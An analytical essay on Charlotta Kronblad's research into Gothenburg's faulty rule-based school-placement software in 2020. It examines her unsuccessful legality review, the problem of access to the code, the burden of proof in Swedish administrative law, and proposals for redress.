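# Charlotta Kronblad on accountability and redress for automated public decisions

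## The Gothenburg school placements and the ways to challenge them

Automated decision-making (ADM) is the use of software to make, or largely determine, decisions about people. Public authorities use it to assess taxes, check benefit claims and allocate school places. Much of this software doesn't use artificial intelligence but applies fixed rules written by people. If a rule is wrong, the program repeats the mistake in every case where the rule applies. Charlotta Kronblad, a Swedish researcher, studies what the people affected can do about such mistakes, and concludes that in Sweden they can do very little.

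Kronblad spent ten years in the legal field, took a PhD in digital transformation at Chalmers University of Technology and now works in the Department of Applied IT at the University of Gothenburg. She came to her main case as a parent in spring 2020, when new software in the City of Gothenburg assigned one of her sons to a school the family had not chosen. She took the city to court, lost, and made the whole episode, including the lawsuit, a research project. Her involvement gave her a close view of events, but much of the published account therefore comes from one party to a dispute. Parts of it can be checked against the city's notices from 2020 and 2021.

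Kronblad tells the story most fully in a chapter of Vinge and Fjaestad's *Algorithmic Rule* (2025), a collection on AI and public administration. She argues that administrative law and the courts cannot correct public decisions that faulty software produces. The people harmed must prove what the code does without being able to see it, and the usual remedy is to appeal one decision at a time. She calls the result algorithmic injustice, a term that covers both the wrong distribution of public resources and the law's failure to put it right. *Justice blind to algorithms?*, from the Stockholm School of Economics, summarises the research in which she, Anna Essén and Magnus Mähring developed this two-part idea. She thinks the legal failure matters more, because administrations that adopt new technology will make errors and the serious harm begins when nobody can correct them.

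### How the system allocated places

Every year Gothenburg must find places for children who are starting school or moving to a new one. Administrators used to do this with spreadsheets. For autumn 2020 the city used a program that assigned places based on the schools parents had requested, the addresses of the children and the schools, and the number of free places at each school.

The program decided all the placements together. A place that goes to one child can't go to another, so each result depends on all the others, and a parent who knows only her own child's result can hardly tell whether it is right. In a statement to the Ministry of Education, the City of Gothenburg (Göteborgs Stad, 2020) also reported five major re-runs of the allocation that spring and countless smaller ones as circumstances changed.

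The school placement system did not use AI. Kronblad says explicitly that it had no self-learning components and that its logic is not hard to understand. This matters to her argument because people often attribute the opacity of public software to models too complex for anyone to read. Anyone with the code and the data could have followed what this program did.

Under the Swedish Education Act, a municipality must place a child at the school the parents want, unless that would override another child's legitimate claim to a school near home. It may also refuse a choice that would cause it considerable organisational or financial difficulty. Kronblad writes that case law requires a city that ranks applicants by distance to use the walking or cycling route, not the straight line. Gothenburg's published rules also measured distance this way. Göteborgs Stad's *Nya beslut om skolplaceringar i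 grundskolan* (2020), a notice of 20 May, gave pupils a right to a school within about two kilometres of home up to year 3, four in years 4 to 6 and eight in years 7 to 9.

The program measured distance in a straight line, which matters in Gothenburg because a large river divides the city. Suppose two children compete for the last place at a school on the north bank. One lives on the same side, two kilometres away on foot. The other lives on the south bank, one kilometre away across the water but seven by the nearest bridge. A lawful ranking puts the first child ahead, but a straight-line ranking gives the place to the second, who then has to cross the river every day. Something like this happened to about a hundred children from Majorna, a district in the city centre, who got places at Lindholmen on the opposite bank and faced a journey by tram, bus and boat. Kronblad also reports that the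 system split her son's class among eight schools and sent four children from one block to four different ones.

The other coding fault concerned parents' wishes, and Kronblad's accounts of it differ. In a 2025 article for the Foundation for European Progressive Studies (FEPS), she writes that the city coded the system to optimise on straight-line distance alone. In her chapter, she writes that the system took too little account of what parents wanted. The chapter's claim fits the results better, because more than three quarters of the children got their first choice. A system that ignored parents' wishes could have achieved that only if most parents had asked for the school it would have picked anyway.

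The city's auditors support her account. In March 2021 they formally criticised the committee of politicians responsible for compulsory schools for serious shortcomings in its handling of school choice. According to Göteborgs Stad's *Stadsrevisionen granskning av verksamhetsåret 2020 avslutad* (2021), this was an *anmärkning*, the more serious of the two grades of criticism the auditors use, though they still recommended that the committee be discharged from liability. In Kronblad's summary of their report, the auditors confirmed that the system used straight-line distances and gave too little weight to parents' wishes, and found that it held wrong addresses for some schools. Unlike the other two faults, the wrong addresses are errors in the data, so a court that read only the code would miss them. The auditors also criticised the school authority for ignoring warnings and for issuing the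 decisions after only a few spot checks.

Two later notices from the city also suggest that straight-line distances played a part in the 2020 placements, though neither describes the code used that year. In Göteborgs Stad's *Skolval 2020* (2020), published that August, the school authority promised to change its placement rules so that they followed the Education Act more clearly. In Göteborgs Stad's *Nu kan vårdnadshavare önska förskoleklass och grundskola för hösten 2021* (2021), published the following January, it assured parents that it would not measure any distances as the crow flies and that the previous year's mistakes would not happen again.

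Other things went wrong besides the code. The city commissioned an external review and published the results in *Extern granskning av arbetet med skolval och skolplaceringar är klar* (Göteborgs Stad, 2020). The reviewers found that parents, managers and politicians had put improper pressure on individual case officers. They also found that instructions had changed during the work, that there was no case-management system, and that some pupils may have received special treatment when particular schools expanded. In the cases they sampled, they found no pupil who had been wrongly placed because of improper pressure. Even so, a strange placement in 2020 could have come from the program, bad data or a person, and it was hard to tell which from the result alone.

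### The results in figures

About 12,000 of the 48,000 pupils in Gothenburg's municipal schools took part in the 2020 allocation. In preliminary figures that Göteborgs Stad gave in May 2020, 78% got their first choice, down from 88% the year before. The share who got none of their choices rose from 4% to 13%. About 875 families had appealed and about 2,500 had asked to change school.

The city cautioned that the two years are hard to compare, because parents could list five schools in 2020 and only three in 2019. But other things equal, a longer list should have lowered the share of children who got none of the schools they listed, and that share more than tripled. The first-choice figure is a little less clear, because parents who can list five schools may be more willing to put a popular one first.

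The results recovered in 2021. Göteborgs Stad's *Beslut om skolplacering i förskoleklass och grundskola* (2021) reports that 85% of children got their first choice and 5% got none of their choices, compared with slightly revised figures of 79% and 13% for 2020. The corrected distances may have helped, but the city had also added places in crowded areas and fewer children needed a placement that year, so the figures don't show how much of the recovery came from better rules.

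None of these numbers measures how many errors were made. Even a lawful allocation disappoints some parents when popular schools are full, and a child may have lost a place unlawfully without the family suspecting it.

### How many children the errors affected

Estimates of the number of wrongly placed children range from 450 to "thousands". The figures appear in Kronblad's chapter and article, a city notice of July 2020 (Göteborgs Stad, *Grundskoleförvaltningen är klar med ansökningar om skolbyten*, 2020), and the announcement of a seminar on her research (Stockholm School of Economics, *Tech seminar*, 2022).

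| Count | Source | What it appears to count |
|---|---|---|
| 450 | Kronblad in Vinge and Fjaestad | Children with a school more than eight kilometres from home, to whom the city offered a correction |
| About 500 | Göteborgs Stad | New decisions for pupils whose school was too far away, or who had a right to another place for other reasons |
| About 700 | Kronblad for FEPS | Children who spent all their lower secondary years at the wrong school |
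| Over 1,000 | Stockholm School of Economics | Children at schools where lawful coding would not have put them |
| "Thousands" | Kronblad for FEPS and in Vinge and Fjaestad | In the article, children who suffered the consequences; in the chapter, children in the wrong schools |

The first two figures come from the city's corrections and are based mainly on distance, so they leave out children who lost a nearby school but were still placed within the limit. The 700 are children who received no correction. The figure of "over 1,000" may combine them with the roughly 500 new decisions, since the sum is not far from it, but the sources do not state this.

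Of the five figures, "over 1,000" is the most clearly defined, but it requires comparing the actual placements with a lawful allocation. Kronblad points out that the same children and schools allow a vast number of lawful allocations. A child in the wrong school under one lawful program might be in the right school under another, so the count depends on which program is used for the comparison. The seminar announcement does not specify one.

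The weakest claim is that thousands of children were in the wrong schools. If the city's percentages refer to families who stated a wish, as they do in the 2021 statistics, roughly 2,350 children missed their first choice in 2020 and about 1,300 more had stated no wish. More than half of these children would have to have been wrongly placed for the total to reach thousands, unless the count also includes children who got their first choice at the expense of someone who lived nearer. The claim is more believable as a loose description of everyone the errors affected, including children displaced by misplaced pupils.

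### Two ways to challenge a placement

Swedish law offered two routes to a parent who thought the placement unlawful. One was an individual appeal against the decision about their own child. Under the Education Act, guardians can appeal certain placement decisions to a national board of appeal for education, *Skolväsendets överklagandenämnd*, within three weeks of receiving the decision. The board examines the merits of the case, including whether the child should have had the place. If the family wins, the board can replace the city's decision or send the case back, and its ruling cannot be appealed. The ruling doesn't change other families' placements, even if the same code produced them.

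The other route was a legality review (*laglighetsprövning*) under the Local Government Act. Any member of the municipality, including everyone registered as living there, can ask an administrative court for one, even without a personal stake in the decision. The deadline is again three weeks, but it normally runs from the day the municipality announces on its official noticeboard that the minutes recording the decision have been approved. The court must annul a decision if the municipality followed the wrong procedure, went beyond its powers, let the wrong body decide or otherwise broke the law, although it may overlook an error that didn't affect the outcome.

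The court can only annul an unlawful decision, not replace it, so it could not have told Gothenburg which school to place each child in. Once an annulment is final, the municipality must undo what it has already carried out, as far as possible. Neither route leads to compensation.

Kronblad chose the legality review and filed her claim in May 2020. She wanted to correct the systematic error rather than change her own son's placement. She reasoned that individual appeals would leave the error in place and help only the children whose parents had the knowledge and the will to appeal. She argued that if the court found the code unlawful, the whole process would be invalid and the city would have to allocate every place again. Another ground for her claim was that Swedish law in 2020 let state agencies, but not municipalities, automate their decisions. A municipality could use software only as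 a decision-support tool, which prepares a decision for an official to make. Parliament changed this with effect from July 2022.

The legality review looks like the collective remedy that Kronblad says is missing, which is a problem for the broadest form of her thesis. But the review has limits. It applies only to decisions, and a program is not a decision, so a claimant can challenge the code only by arguing that it made the placements unlawful. The review is also unavailable where another statute provides a special way to appeal, as the Education Act does for some placements. And the court may consider only the circumstances that the claimant raised before the deadline, so a parent had a few weeks to say what was wrong with a program she had never seen. The auditors' findings on that program came out more than ten months after the placements. The court did rule on Kronblad's claim, but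 rejected it because she had not proved her account of how the city made the decisions.

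## Responsibility for a purchased system and access to its code

Parents need to know that a program was used before they can challenge it. Gothenburg posted its school placements on the city website at 4 p.m. on 30 April 2020. According to Kronblad's chapter in Vinge and Fjaestad, the school authority did not tell families that it had used an algorithmic system.

### How families discovered the system

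In 2023 Lisen Selander, Sirkka Jarvenpaa and Kronblad published a study of how "non-users" discover automated decisions. Non-users are subject to a program's decisions but never operate it. An operator can change the inputs and see the results. As Kronblad summarises the research, a parent who sees only her own family's details and result has almost no chance of detecting a systematic error, so people have to pool and compare the decisions they receive.

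The events of that spring show why it helps to compare cases. One odd placement could result from a typing error or an unusually popular school. But on the first evening the parents in her son's class phoned one another and learnt how widely the city had scattered the class, which an error in one child's file could not explain. They still believed that only their school was affected, and that the authority would fix the problem once they pointed it out. Then they heard of similar cases in other districts, including the Majorna children sent across the river. A common cause now looked likely, and the placements across the river suggested that the system had ignored the river when measuring distance.

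Kronblad adds that, besides data, such a discovery requires someone with the technical skill to work out how the system reached its results, and a group with social contacts, emotional energy and a way to reach the media. Families without these resources depend on others who have them. Even a well-organised group may establish that a rule went wrong across the city but be unable to say which children would have got different schools under the correct rule.

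The errors in Gothenburg were also relatively easy to discover. They placed children in schools on the wrong side of a river, and they affected whole classes, whose families already knew each other. A fault that cost scattered benefit claimants a small sum each month would give none of them a reason to contact the others. Researchers can't easily study groups that never formed, so the Gothenburg case probably makes such errors look easier to discover than they usually are.

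### The model of organisational ignoring

The school authority, unlike the parents, could have examined the system. In 2024 Kronblad, Essén and Mähring published a model of how it failed to do so, based on a case study of the placements. Their central term is organisational ignoring, which the Stockholm School of Economics explains as public institutions keeping themselves and others from seeing a system's faults instead of dealing with them. The result is blackboxing, which means making a system impossible to inspect, whether through its technology or through how institutions behave around it. Kronblad likens the simple Gothenburg program to a white box wrapped in black paper.

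The sequence begins with avoidance. The software company warned the authority that using straight-line distances would produce anomalous results, and headteachers also raised concerns, but the authority went ahead. It made only a few spot checks before releasing the placements. Its own rules required staff to refer decisions that went against parents' wishes to a supervisor, but they didn't. The person who formally made the decisions had not seen them. In the model, this avoidance produced the social injustice by letting the errors multiply until the placements reached the parents.

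A small check would have caught at least the worst results. The 450 children placed more than eight kilometres from home made up about one in 27 of all placements. Someone who measured the real route to school for 20 random placements would have had a nearly even chance of missing all of these children. With 100 placements, the chance of finding at least one was about 98%. But a check of distance limits alone would have missed a child who lost a nearby place to someone across the water and was placed at another school within the limit.

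According to the city auditors, as Kronblad reports them, the authority avoided looking at the placements because it worried that administrators might be tempted to alter individual decisions. The worry had some basis, since the external reviewers for Göteborgs Stad found improper pressure on case officers. But the authority could have let staff inspect the placements without letting them make changes, so the risk of tampering doesn't justify sending out thousands of decisions almost unread.

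Kronblad writes that the authority withheld the algorithm from people who asked for it and gave the responsible politicians inadequate information. The city's notices partly support her account. On 20 May 2020, Göteborgs Stad apologised and said it had not done the placement work well enough, but did not mention software. In August, it promised the politicians on the school committee more information about school choice and more influence over it, which suggests that they had lacked both.

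Yet the May notice also announced an internal review to establish what had happened, so the officials behind it may not have known the cause themselves. By then the authority had begun to correct the longest journeys, and it later commissioned an outside review and published the critical findings. These steps suggest that the authority was not set on hiding its mistakes, though none of them gave anyone access to the code.

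In Kronblad's account, the last step is denial, which turns a social injustice into a legal one. The city told the court that the program was only a decision-support tool, and the court applied its usual procedural rules as if the software made no difference. Kronblad thinks the court's part in this stems from society's limited understanding of automated decisions.

It is less clear whether all this ignoring was deliberate. *Juggling ambiguity in sustained ignoring work* (Essén and Alvesson, 2026) describes wilful ignorance as intentional bypassing and blocking, and distinguishes it from a lack of knowledge. Kronblad is more cautious about Gothenburg. In her article for FEPS (2025), she writes that trust in technology blinded the city, probably without intent, and that users can blackbox a system intentionally or unintentionally. Her argument about redress doesn't depend on intent, because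 the effect on the parents is the same either way. But the model applies the word "ignoring" both to an official who disregards a clear warning and to a judge who applies an old rule to a new kind of case, although the official has done something worse. The model is also based on the Gothenburg events, so other cases would be needed to show how often institutions behave this way.

### Who answers for software that an authority buys

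An authority that buys a program can argue that it relied on the experts who wrote it. Gothenburg can't easily argue this if, as Kronblad reports, the experts had warned it what would go wrong. By her account, the authority itself decided to use straight-line distances. The source for the warning is her summary of the auditors' report; Göteborgs Stad's short announcement of the audit doesn't mention it.

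Kronblad has published little about procurement. She writes that the people who use automated decision systems should take responsibility for implementing them and commit to understanding them. This would apply to purchased systems as well as those built in-house, but she doesn't say how an authority and its supplier should divide the blame or what their contract should require.

The book's editors, Vinge and Fjaestad, make the stronger statement that decision-makers have a duty to understand and explain the power society has given them, and can never delegate this responsibility to outside developers. They would prefer public bodies to design and code their own systems, ideally as open source, though they accept that most countries can't drop their suppliers all at once.

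Gothenburg could easily have met a duty to understand the program. The authority needed to know how the program measured distance and whether the law allowed that method, and the supplier had already raised the subject. The duty is harder to meet when a supplier doesn't disclose a fault or doesn't know of it. An authority can then protect itself only by testing the results before releasing them.

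In-house coding probably would not have helped in 2020, because an authority that disregards an outside company's warning may well disregard its own programmers. The editors also propose algorithmic auditing, in which an impartial body would check that a program does what its owner says it does and nothing else. Gothenburg's program might have passed such an audit, because it measured straight lines exactly as instructed. To catch the fault, the auditor would have had to compare the instruction with the Education Act and the case law on distances, which is more a lawyer's job than a programmer's.

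### Requests for the code

Kronblad writes in her FEPS article that she asked the city for the algorithm in about 20 emails and never received it. She told the court that she never received a decision rejecting her request either.

Swedish law appeared to favour Kronblad. Under the principle of public access, as Vinge and Fjaestad summarise it, anyone may generally see documents that a public authority holds and has received or compiled, and the authority must release them without delay. Secrecy law makes exceptions, for instance for some business information.

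The missing refusal matters because an applicant who gets no answer can be worse off than one who is openly refused. Under the Public Access to Information and Secrecy Act, an applicant whom an official turns down can ask the authority for a written decision and appeal it to an administrative court of appeal, which can order the authority to release the document. If the authority doesn't answer, the court has no decision to review. The applicant can complain to the Parliamentary Ombudsman, who may criticise the delay but can't order anyone to hand over a document.

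The principle of public access can cover source code. In Trelleborg, a municipality in southern Sweden that automated decisions on social assistance, a journalist appealed against a refusal to release the program's source code, and the administrative court of appeal held that the principle applied. That ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the code of a purchased program can be harder to obtain. If the supplier keeps the source code and delivers only a working program, the authority can argue that it doesn't hold the document. The supplier may also object that the code contains trade secrets. Still, Kronblad would have had a realistic chance on appeal if she had received a formal refusal.

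She doesn't say in her chapter or article whether she demanded a written decision. If she didn't, she missed the step that could have put the question of access before a court. If she did and the city still didn't answer, the public-access system has a serious gap, because an authority could defeat a legal right by ignoring emails.

The source code might not have been the most useful document. If the supplier's program offered several ways to measure distance, the code would have shown the options, but the settings or the city's instructions would have shown which one the city picked. The supplier's warning, if it came in writing, would have been more useful than either. A letter received by an authority is normally a public document, and any parent could have understood this one. But parents had no reason to ask for a warning they had never heard of. Kronblad writes that the auditors disclosed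 it in their report of March 2021.

### Whether ordinary reasons would have been enough

Kronblad considers transparency an improvement but far from a remedy. She argues that an authority that only publishes its code places almost impossible demands on individuals, who must interpret a complex system before they can defend their rights. Vinge and Fjaestad agree that open code alone gives citizens little influence.

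Jacob Livingston Slosser, Henrik Palmer Olsen and Thomas Hildebrandt doubt that citizens need to see inside the program at all. In *Thoughts on the Black Box* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), they distinguish a causal explanation, which describes how a decision came about, from a legal one, which states the rules and facts that justify it. A caseworker who turns down a benefit claim must give reasons that the claimant can use to appeal or apply again, but the law doesn't require her to explain what went on in her brain. They want automated decisions to meet that same standard, "no more, no less".

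They check this with an adapted Turing test. A human official and a program each draft a decision in the same case, and a senior official, who doesn't know which draft is which, picks the more convincing one and signs it. The agency remains fully responsible for the decision, and citizens can question it in ordinary language.

Gothenburg is a hard case for this view. In the earlier example, a child within walking distance of a school on the north bank loses a place there to a child from across the river. An ordinary letter would tell the losing family that the school was full and that pupils living nearer had priority. This sounds lawful, and the official who signs it may believe it. But the city had promised in its published rules to use walking or cycling distance, so the family would read "nearer" in that sense and have no reason to object. A legal explanation can cite the correct rule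 while the program applies another, and the reader can't tell.

A more specific letter could have exposed the fault without anyone seeing the code. If it had stated the distance the program used for the child, parents could have checked the figure against a map. The family on the south bank would have noticed the error at once, because the letter would have listed one kilometre for a seven-kilometre route. Parents could also have asked the authority how it measured distance, and a truthful one-sentence reply would have revealed the error. Slosser, Olsen and Hildebrandt are right that such an answer needn't involve any mathematics, but the authority has to know how its program works and be willing to explain it.

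Their other proposal fits school placements poorly. In Verfassungsblog they limit the model to a small set of decisions, in which officials prepare cases in writing and rely on their earlier decisions in similar ones. Because school placements depend on one another, a human official could not draft one child's decision separately for comparison. They also concede that the reasons authorities give today may be too thin, and that making them the standard could keep them that way. In Gothenburg such reasons would probably have left the error hidden. Reasons that gave the actual distances would have provided many families with what they needed.

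### Whether the fault lay with the bureaucracy

Tim Worstall thinks Kronblad blames the wrong thing. *This is a complaint about bureaucratic smokeblowing, not AI*, his reply to one of her articles, was published by the Adam Smith Institute, a British free-market think tank. He says the council forgot to include a large river in its program, the kind of stupid mistake every organisation makes. In his view, the real harm comes afterwards, when officials refuse for years to admit or correct the mistake. He calls this "a problem with bureaucracy, not algos", and concludes that society should hand fewer tasks to bureaucracies because they lack the outside correction that markets and competition provide.

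Much of this is close to what Kronblad says herself. She considers the program simple and blames the institutions around it for making it impossible to inspect. The external review also supports Worstall, because it describes problems that did not require an algorithm. The school-choice and school-change processes ran in parallel under different management, and the lack of a case-management system created a risk that staff had missed central information or changed decisions without good grounds.

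The software still made the bureaucratic failure that Worstall describes easier to commit and harder for outsiders to detect. When administrators allocated places by spreadsheet, someone had to handle the placements, and a person who knew the city would probably have hesitated before sending a hundred children from Majorna across the river. The program let the authority issue thousands of decisions that nobody had read. It also applied one bad instruction to the whole city at once, and officials could trust it without understanding it.

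His remedy is less convincing than his diagnosis. A private company did notice the problem and warned its customer, the city, which was free to ignore the warning and had little to lose by doing so. The families who were harmed were not the customer and could not switch to another allocation system. They needed an outside body with the power to hold the city to account, which in Sweden is supposed to be the administrative court.

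## Proving in court that the system broke the law

Kronblad applied to the Gothenburg Administrative Court for a legality review, asking it to examine how the city had made its decisions and the code behind them. According to her chapter for Vinge and Fjaestad, she argued that software had made the decisions, which the law did not yet allow in a municipality. She separately argued that the placements themselves were unlawful, because the program measured distance in straight lines and disregarded parents' wishes, and because the errors then spread from child to child across the city.

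Proving that software made the decisions requires evidence of what officials did between the program's final run and the publication of the results. That evidence isn't needed to prove that the distances were wrong, which depends on what the program calculated. A placement that breaks the Education Act is unlawful even if an official approved it.

The city replied that it had not automated the decisions, because the program was only a decision-support tool, and that it had done its best to take parents' wishes into account. According to Kronblad, the city submitted no evidence for either statement. Its description of the program as a support tool also addressed only the claim about automation.

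### Working out the code from the results

Kronblad had never received the code, so she deduced what the algorithm must have looked like from the placements it had produced. In her article for FEPS, she describes giving the court a list and analysis of those placements.

Such a deduction needs only cases in which the lawful rule and the suspected rule give different results, not a reconstruction of the whole program. Suppose two children both wanted the last place at a school, one nearer on foot and the other nearer in a straight line. If the second child got the place, the pair is evidence for the straight-line rule. One pair proves little, because the winner may have had priority for some other reason or an official may have intervened. But if the child nearer in a straight line won in all of 20 such pairs, chance would be a poor explanation. The odds would be about one in a million if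 each result were a coin toss, though the real odds would be less extreme because placements depend on one another.

To analyse placements properly, a parent needs the addresses and wishes of the children who lost as well as those who won. Neither Kronblad's chapter nor her article reproduces the analysis, so it is hard to judge how strong it was. The auditors later confirmed her conclusion about distances. Her evidence was much less suited to the claim about automation, because no analysis of placements could have shown who made the decisions. An official who approves every line of the program's list produces the same placements as a program that needs no approval.

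### The ruling and the refusals of leave

The court rejected Kronblad's application. It held that, because the parties disagreed about the facts, she had to disprove the city's account and prove that the decisions were "made by computer software and not by municipal delegates". Her analysis of the results was not enough. The court never looked at the code, which Kronblad concludes she would have needed to win.

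The code would probably not have proved automation either, because the same program can run whether officials read every proposal or none. The names of the officials who made the decisions, the time they spent and the number of proposals they changed would have been better evidence. Spending one minute on each of about 12,000 placements would take one person 200 hours, or five working weeks, and the city re-ran the allocation several times that spring. If the city couldn't show that anyone had done this work, the court would have had good reason to doubt that officials had decided much.

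The city's defence still had some basis. Its external reviewers found that case officers were under pressure, which would have been pointless if the officers had no influence over placements. An official also formally made the decisions, though, according to the audit, without seeing them. The sentence Kronblad quotes from the ruling leaves open whether an official who approves a decision unseen has made it. An official who reads the proposals and changes some of them is doing something different from one who signs the whole list unread, and a court can find out which happened. Vinge and Fjaestad therefore go too far in thinking that the line between decision support and decision-making has no substance in practice, a view they base on people's tendency to trust what machines produce and find it hard to reject.

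The court's view of the distances is less clear, because Kronblad quotes none of its reasoning on them. The court may have given none, which would leave the stronger part of her case unanswered, or it may have placed the same burden on her there, requiring her to prove something the city could have settled in one sentence.

Kronblad appealed, arguing that the court had neglected its duty to investigate and should have shifted the burden of proof. The administrative court of appeal refused leave to appeal. In December 2020 she appealed that refusal to the Supreme Administrative Court, arguing that people without access to the algorithm and its data can't prove their case, and that courts can't assess it either. She also argued that the country needed guidance because legislation to let municipalities automate decisions was coming. While she waited, the auditors published their report, and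 she submitted it as new evidence. The court refused leave in a standard reply without reasons.

Kronblad writes that the blindness of the courts "extends all the way to the top". The Supreme Administrative Court's final refusal to hear the case is weak evidence for this. The court selects cases mainly for the guidance they can give, considers new evidence only for special reasons, and takes no position on the merits when it refuses leave to appeal. It may have thought that a ruling on the ban on municipal automation would be of little future use, since Parliament was likely to lift the ban. But the question of who must prove what a public program does would outlast the ban, and the court passed up an early chance to answer it.

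### Whether existing law already offered a solution

Only the city held the code and the records, so it could have shown how the program worked far more easily than Kronblad could. She concludes that the court should have moved the burden of proof to the city, or requested the material itself under its duty to investigate.

A court must first make sure it has the evidence the case requires, and the burden of proof settles the outcome only if a disputed fact remains uncertain afterwards. In a legality review, this duty to investigate is limited because the claimant chooses the grounds and the court can't add others. But Kronblad had raised the issue of distances herself, so the court could have sent the city one written question about how the program measured the distance from home to school. A Swedish court can also order a party to produce a document, though Kronblad doesn't report asking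 for such an order.

Kronblad suspects that the court had a limited understanding of automated decisions, but that would not excuse its passivity. Swedish courts were adopting new technology quickly at the time. *When digitalization hit the court* (2025), a study based on workshops with 200 court professionals between 2020 and 2023, describes the sudden arrival of online trials during the pandemic. Running a video hearing doesn't teach a judge to read code, but a judge in this case could have asked who read the placements before the city published them without knowing anything about code.

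The law on the burden of proof was also more favourable to Kronblad than the ruling suggests. Ten years earlier, Regeringsrätten (2010), as the Supreme Administrative Court was then called, ruled in a case about a land sale in Karlskrona that the complainant in a legality review must normally show that a municipal decision is unlawful. But it also held that the burden can shift to the municipality in certain situations. The municipality has some responsibility for the investigation and, depending on the type of decision and the objections to it, must be able to show the basis for its decision.

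In that case, residents successfully challenged Karlskrona's sale of a hotel site to a construction company for 5 million kronor, which they argued was too little. They produced documents showing that a rival had offered 5.5 million in 2005 and 7 million once the terms became known. To defend the price, the municipality could point only to its own survey of land prices, with no open tender or independent valuation.

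On the same day, Regeringsrätten (2010) rejected a similar complaint about a property exchange in Årjäng. The municipality had an independent valuation, made shortly after the deal. It valued the land the municipality sold at slightly less than the price received, and the land it bought at well above the price paid. The complainant offered only general criticism and his own view of the properties. Swedish law reports list both judgments under one reference, RÅ 2010 ref. 119. Together they suggest that a municipality is likely to lose if it can't document its decision and the claimant has specific evidence, but that a vague complaint won't defeat a documented decision.

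Kronblad's claim about distances looks closer to the Karlskrona case. She had made a specific objection and analysed the placements, and by her account the city gave the court only its own assertion in reply. Her position was in one respect worse than that of the Karlskrona residents, who had the rival's bids, and that is a reason to ask more of the city.

The court that rejected her application later cited the 2010 rule in two cases about school placements. In June 2024, Förvaltningsrätten i Göteborg (2024), the Gothenburg Administrative Court, annulled the placement of a child whose parent had asked for the school an older brother attended. The city's written rules put siblings first and distance second. But the city told the court it had given four places to children with a "guarantee", those with at most one school within the distance the city defines as near home. The court held that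 the rules left no room for putting the guarantee first. In a parallel judgment the same day, Förvaltningsrätten i Göteborg (2024) annulled another placement for the same reason, in a case involving a school where 21 children had guaranteed places.

These families won without seeing any code, because the city explained how it had ranked the children and the court compared the explanation with the rules. The judgments show that the court can review the logic of an allocation when it knows that logic. They are weaker evidence that the court will shift the burden of proof, since the city didn't dispute that the older siblings attended the schools.

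In a different judgment, *HFD 2024 ref. 62* (2024), Sweden's Supreme Administrative Court (Högsta förvaltningsdomstolen) held that a municipality had to prove with a high degree of probability that a woman had lied about living alone before it could reclaim social assistance from her. Kronblad cites the judgment to show that municipalities have had to account for the basis of their decisions, but it does not establish that duty. It also came four years after Kronblad's case, so the Gothenburg court could not have followed it.

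One part of the ruling helps her, however. The court said that judges must consider each party's ability to obtain evidence when deciding how much proof to require. The municipality had asked for a lower standard because it found living arrangements hard to investigate. The court refused, partly because social services can obtain bank statements and other information about the people they support. By the same reasoning, a court could leave the burden of proof on a parent but require less evidence when only the city holds the records. An analysis of placements might then be enough unless the city rebutted it.

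Swedish law therefore already had ways to deal with the problem Kronblad describes, but the passages she quotes from the ruling give no sign that the court considered them. This weakens her claim that the procedural rules are out of date. The rules may still be inadequate, though, because claimants can't easily tell in advance whether a burden of proof that can shift "in certain situations" will shift in their case.

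### What a claimant would have to prove now

Kronblad writes that since the July 2022 reform, municipalities can also let software make final decisions on school places. Proving that software made a placement would no longer be enough to show that the placement was unlawful. Whether software made the decision, the point on which she lost in 2020, would therefore hardly matter, and a city would gain little by calling its program a support tool.

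A parent would still have to show that the placement broke the Education Act or the city's own rules. If a child loses a place at the nearest school because of a wrong measurement, the family can prove what it asked for and how far the child has to walk. But only the city knows which children got the places and what distance the program calculated for each of them. The reform did not remove this difficulty, and it eliminated a ground of challenge that didn't require knowing what the program had calculated.

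### The comparison with the Post Office scandal

Kronblad compares Gothenburg with the British Post Office scandal. Horizon, an accounting system that the Post Office introduced in 1999, reported shortfalls that didn't exist, and courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local branches. English courts presumed that a computer was working correctly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't. Parliament had abolished a rule requiring prosecutors to show that the computer worked properly. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice called for evidence on whether to change the presumption.

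In both countries, an institution held the records of its own system, and the people it harmed had to find the fault without them. The legal problems differed, though. British prosecutors had to prove guilt, and the presumption that the computer was correct let them do so with figures from Horizon. The Gothenburg court required Kronblad to prove that a program had made the decisions at all. It did not presume that the program was correct, so abolishing a presumption like the English one would not have helped her.

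The two systems also had different faults. Worstall, in his reply for the Adam Smith Institute, says people in the industry told him that Horizon counted incomplete transactions as complete, so a repeated transaction appeared twice. That is a malfunction, whereas Gothenburg's program measured distance as the city had instructed. The consequences were also much more serious for the sub-postmasters, some of whom went to prison.

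The cases are most alike in that exposing the errors took access to the institution responsible. In the civil case that the sub-postmasters won in 2019, the Post Office had to disclose internal records of errors, which helped the court find that Horizon could create false shortfalls. In Gothenburg, auditors with access to the school authority exposed the errors. Both cases suggest that access to the institution's records matters more than which side has the burden of proof.

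### Reversing the burden of proof

Kronblad thinks it reasonable to reverse the burden of proof in algorithmic cases. But if the reversal applied only to decisions made by an algorithm, a claimant would first have to prove that an algorithm had made the decision, which Kronblad could not do in her own lawsuit. To avoid this problem, the rule would have to apply whenever an authority uses software to make or prepare a decision. Gothenburg had admitted using software in this way when it called the program a support tool.

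But a rule that broad would cover a large share of public administration. Since a legality review requires no personal stake, any resident could allege an unspecified fault and leave the city to disprove it. Tests can show that a program handled certain cases correctly, but rarely that it contains no errors. A court could then overturn a lawful decision because the authority kept poor records, and in a school allocation another child might lose a place as a result.

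Kronblad could reply that the authority chose the system and can keep better records, while the parent can do neither. This is a good argument for making the authority explain what its program did, but a weaker one for making it disprove every suspicion.

A supplier may also object to disclosure because it wants to protect its code from competitors, and an agency that screens claims for fraud has reason to hide its selection rules from fraudsters. Neither concern is a strong reason for secrecy in school placements, where a city can reveal how it measures distance without disclosing a supplier's code. In more sensitive cases a judge or an independent expert could examine the material privately, although the claimant would then have to trust an assessment she couldn't check.

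A narrower rule could put the 2010 judgment into statute. The claimant would have to identify a specific fault and offer some evidence of it, such as a ranking that doesn't fit the walking routes. The authority would then have to disclose the rule and settings the program used, the data it held on the claimant, and what any official did with the result. If the authority didn't disclose this, the court could accept the claimant's version.

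The placements across the river in 2020 would easily have met that threshold. The city would have had to reveal the straight-line setting during the lawsuit, and the parents would not have had to wait for the auditors. A parent who only distrusted computers would not have met the threshold. The rule would help less if someone receives one plausible decision and knows nobody else in the same position. She can't point to a suspicious pattern, so a court should accept much weaker evidence from her, particularly if the authority's letter left out the figures she would need to check the decision.

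## Correcting every affected decision, and her proposals for Swedish and EU law

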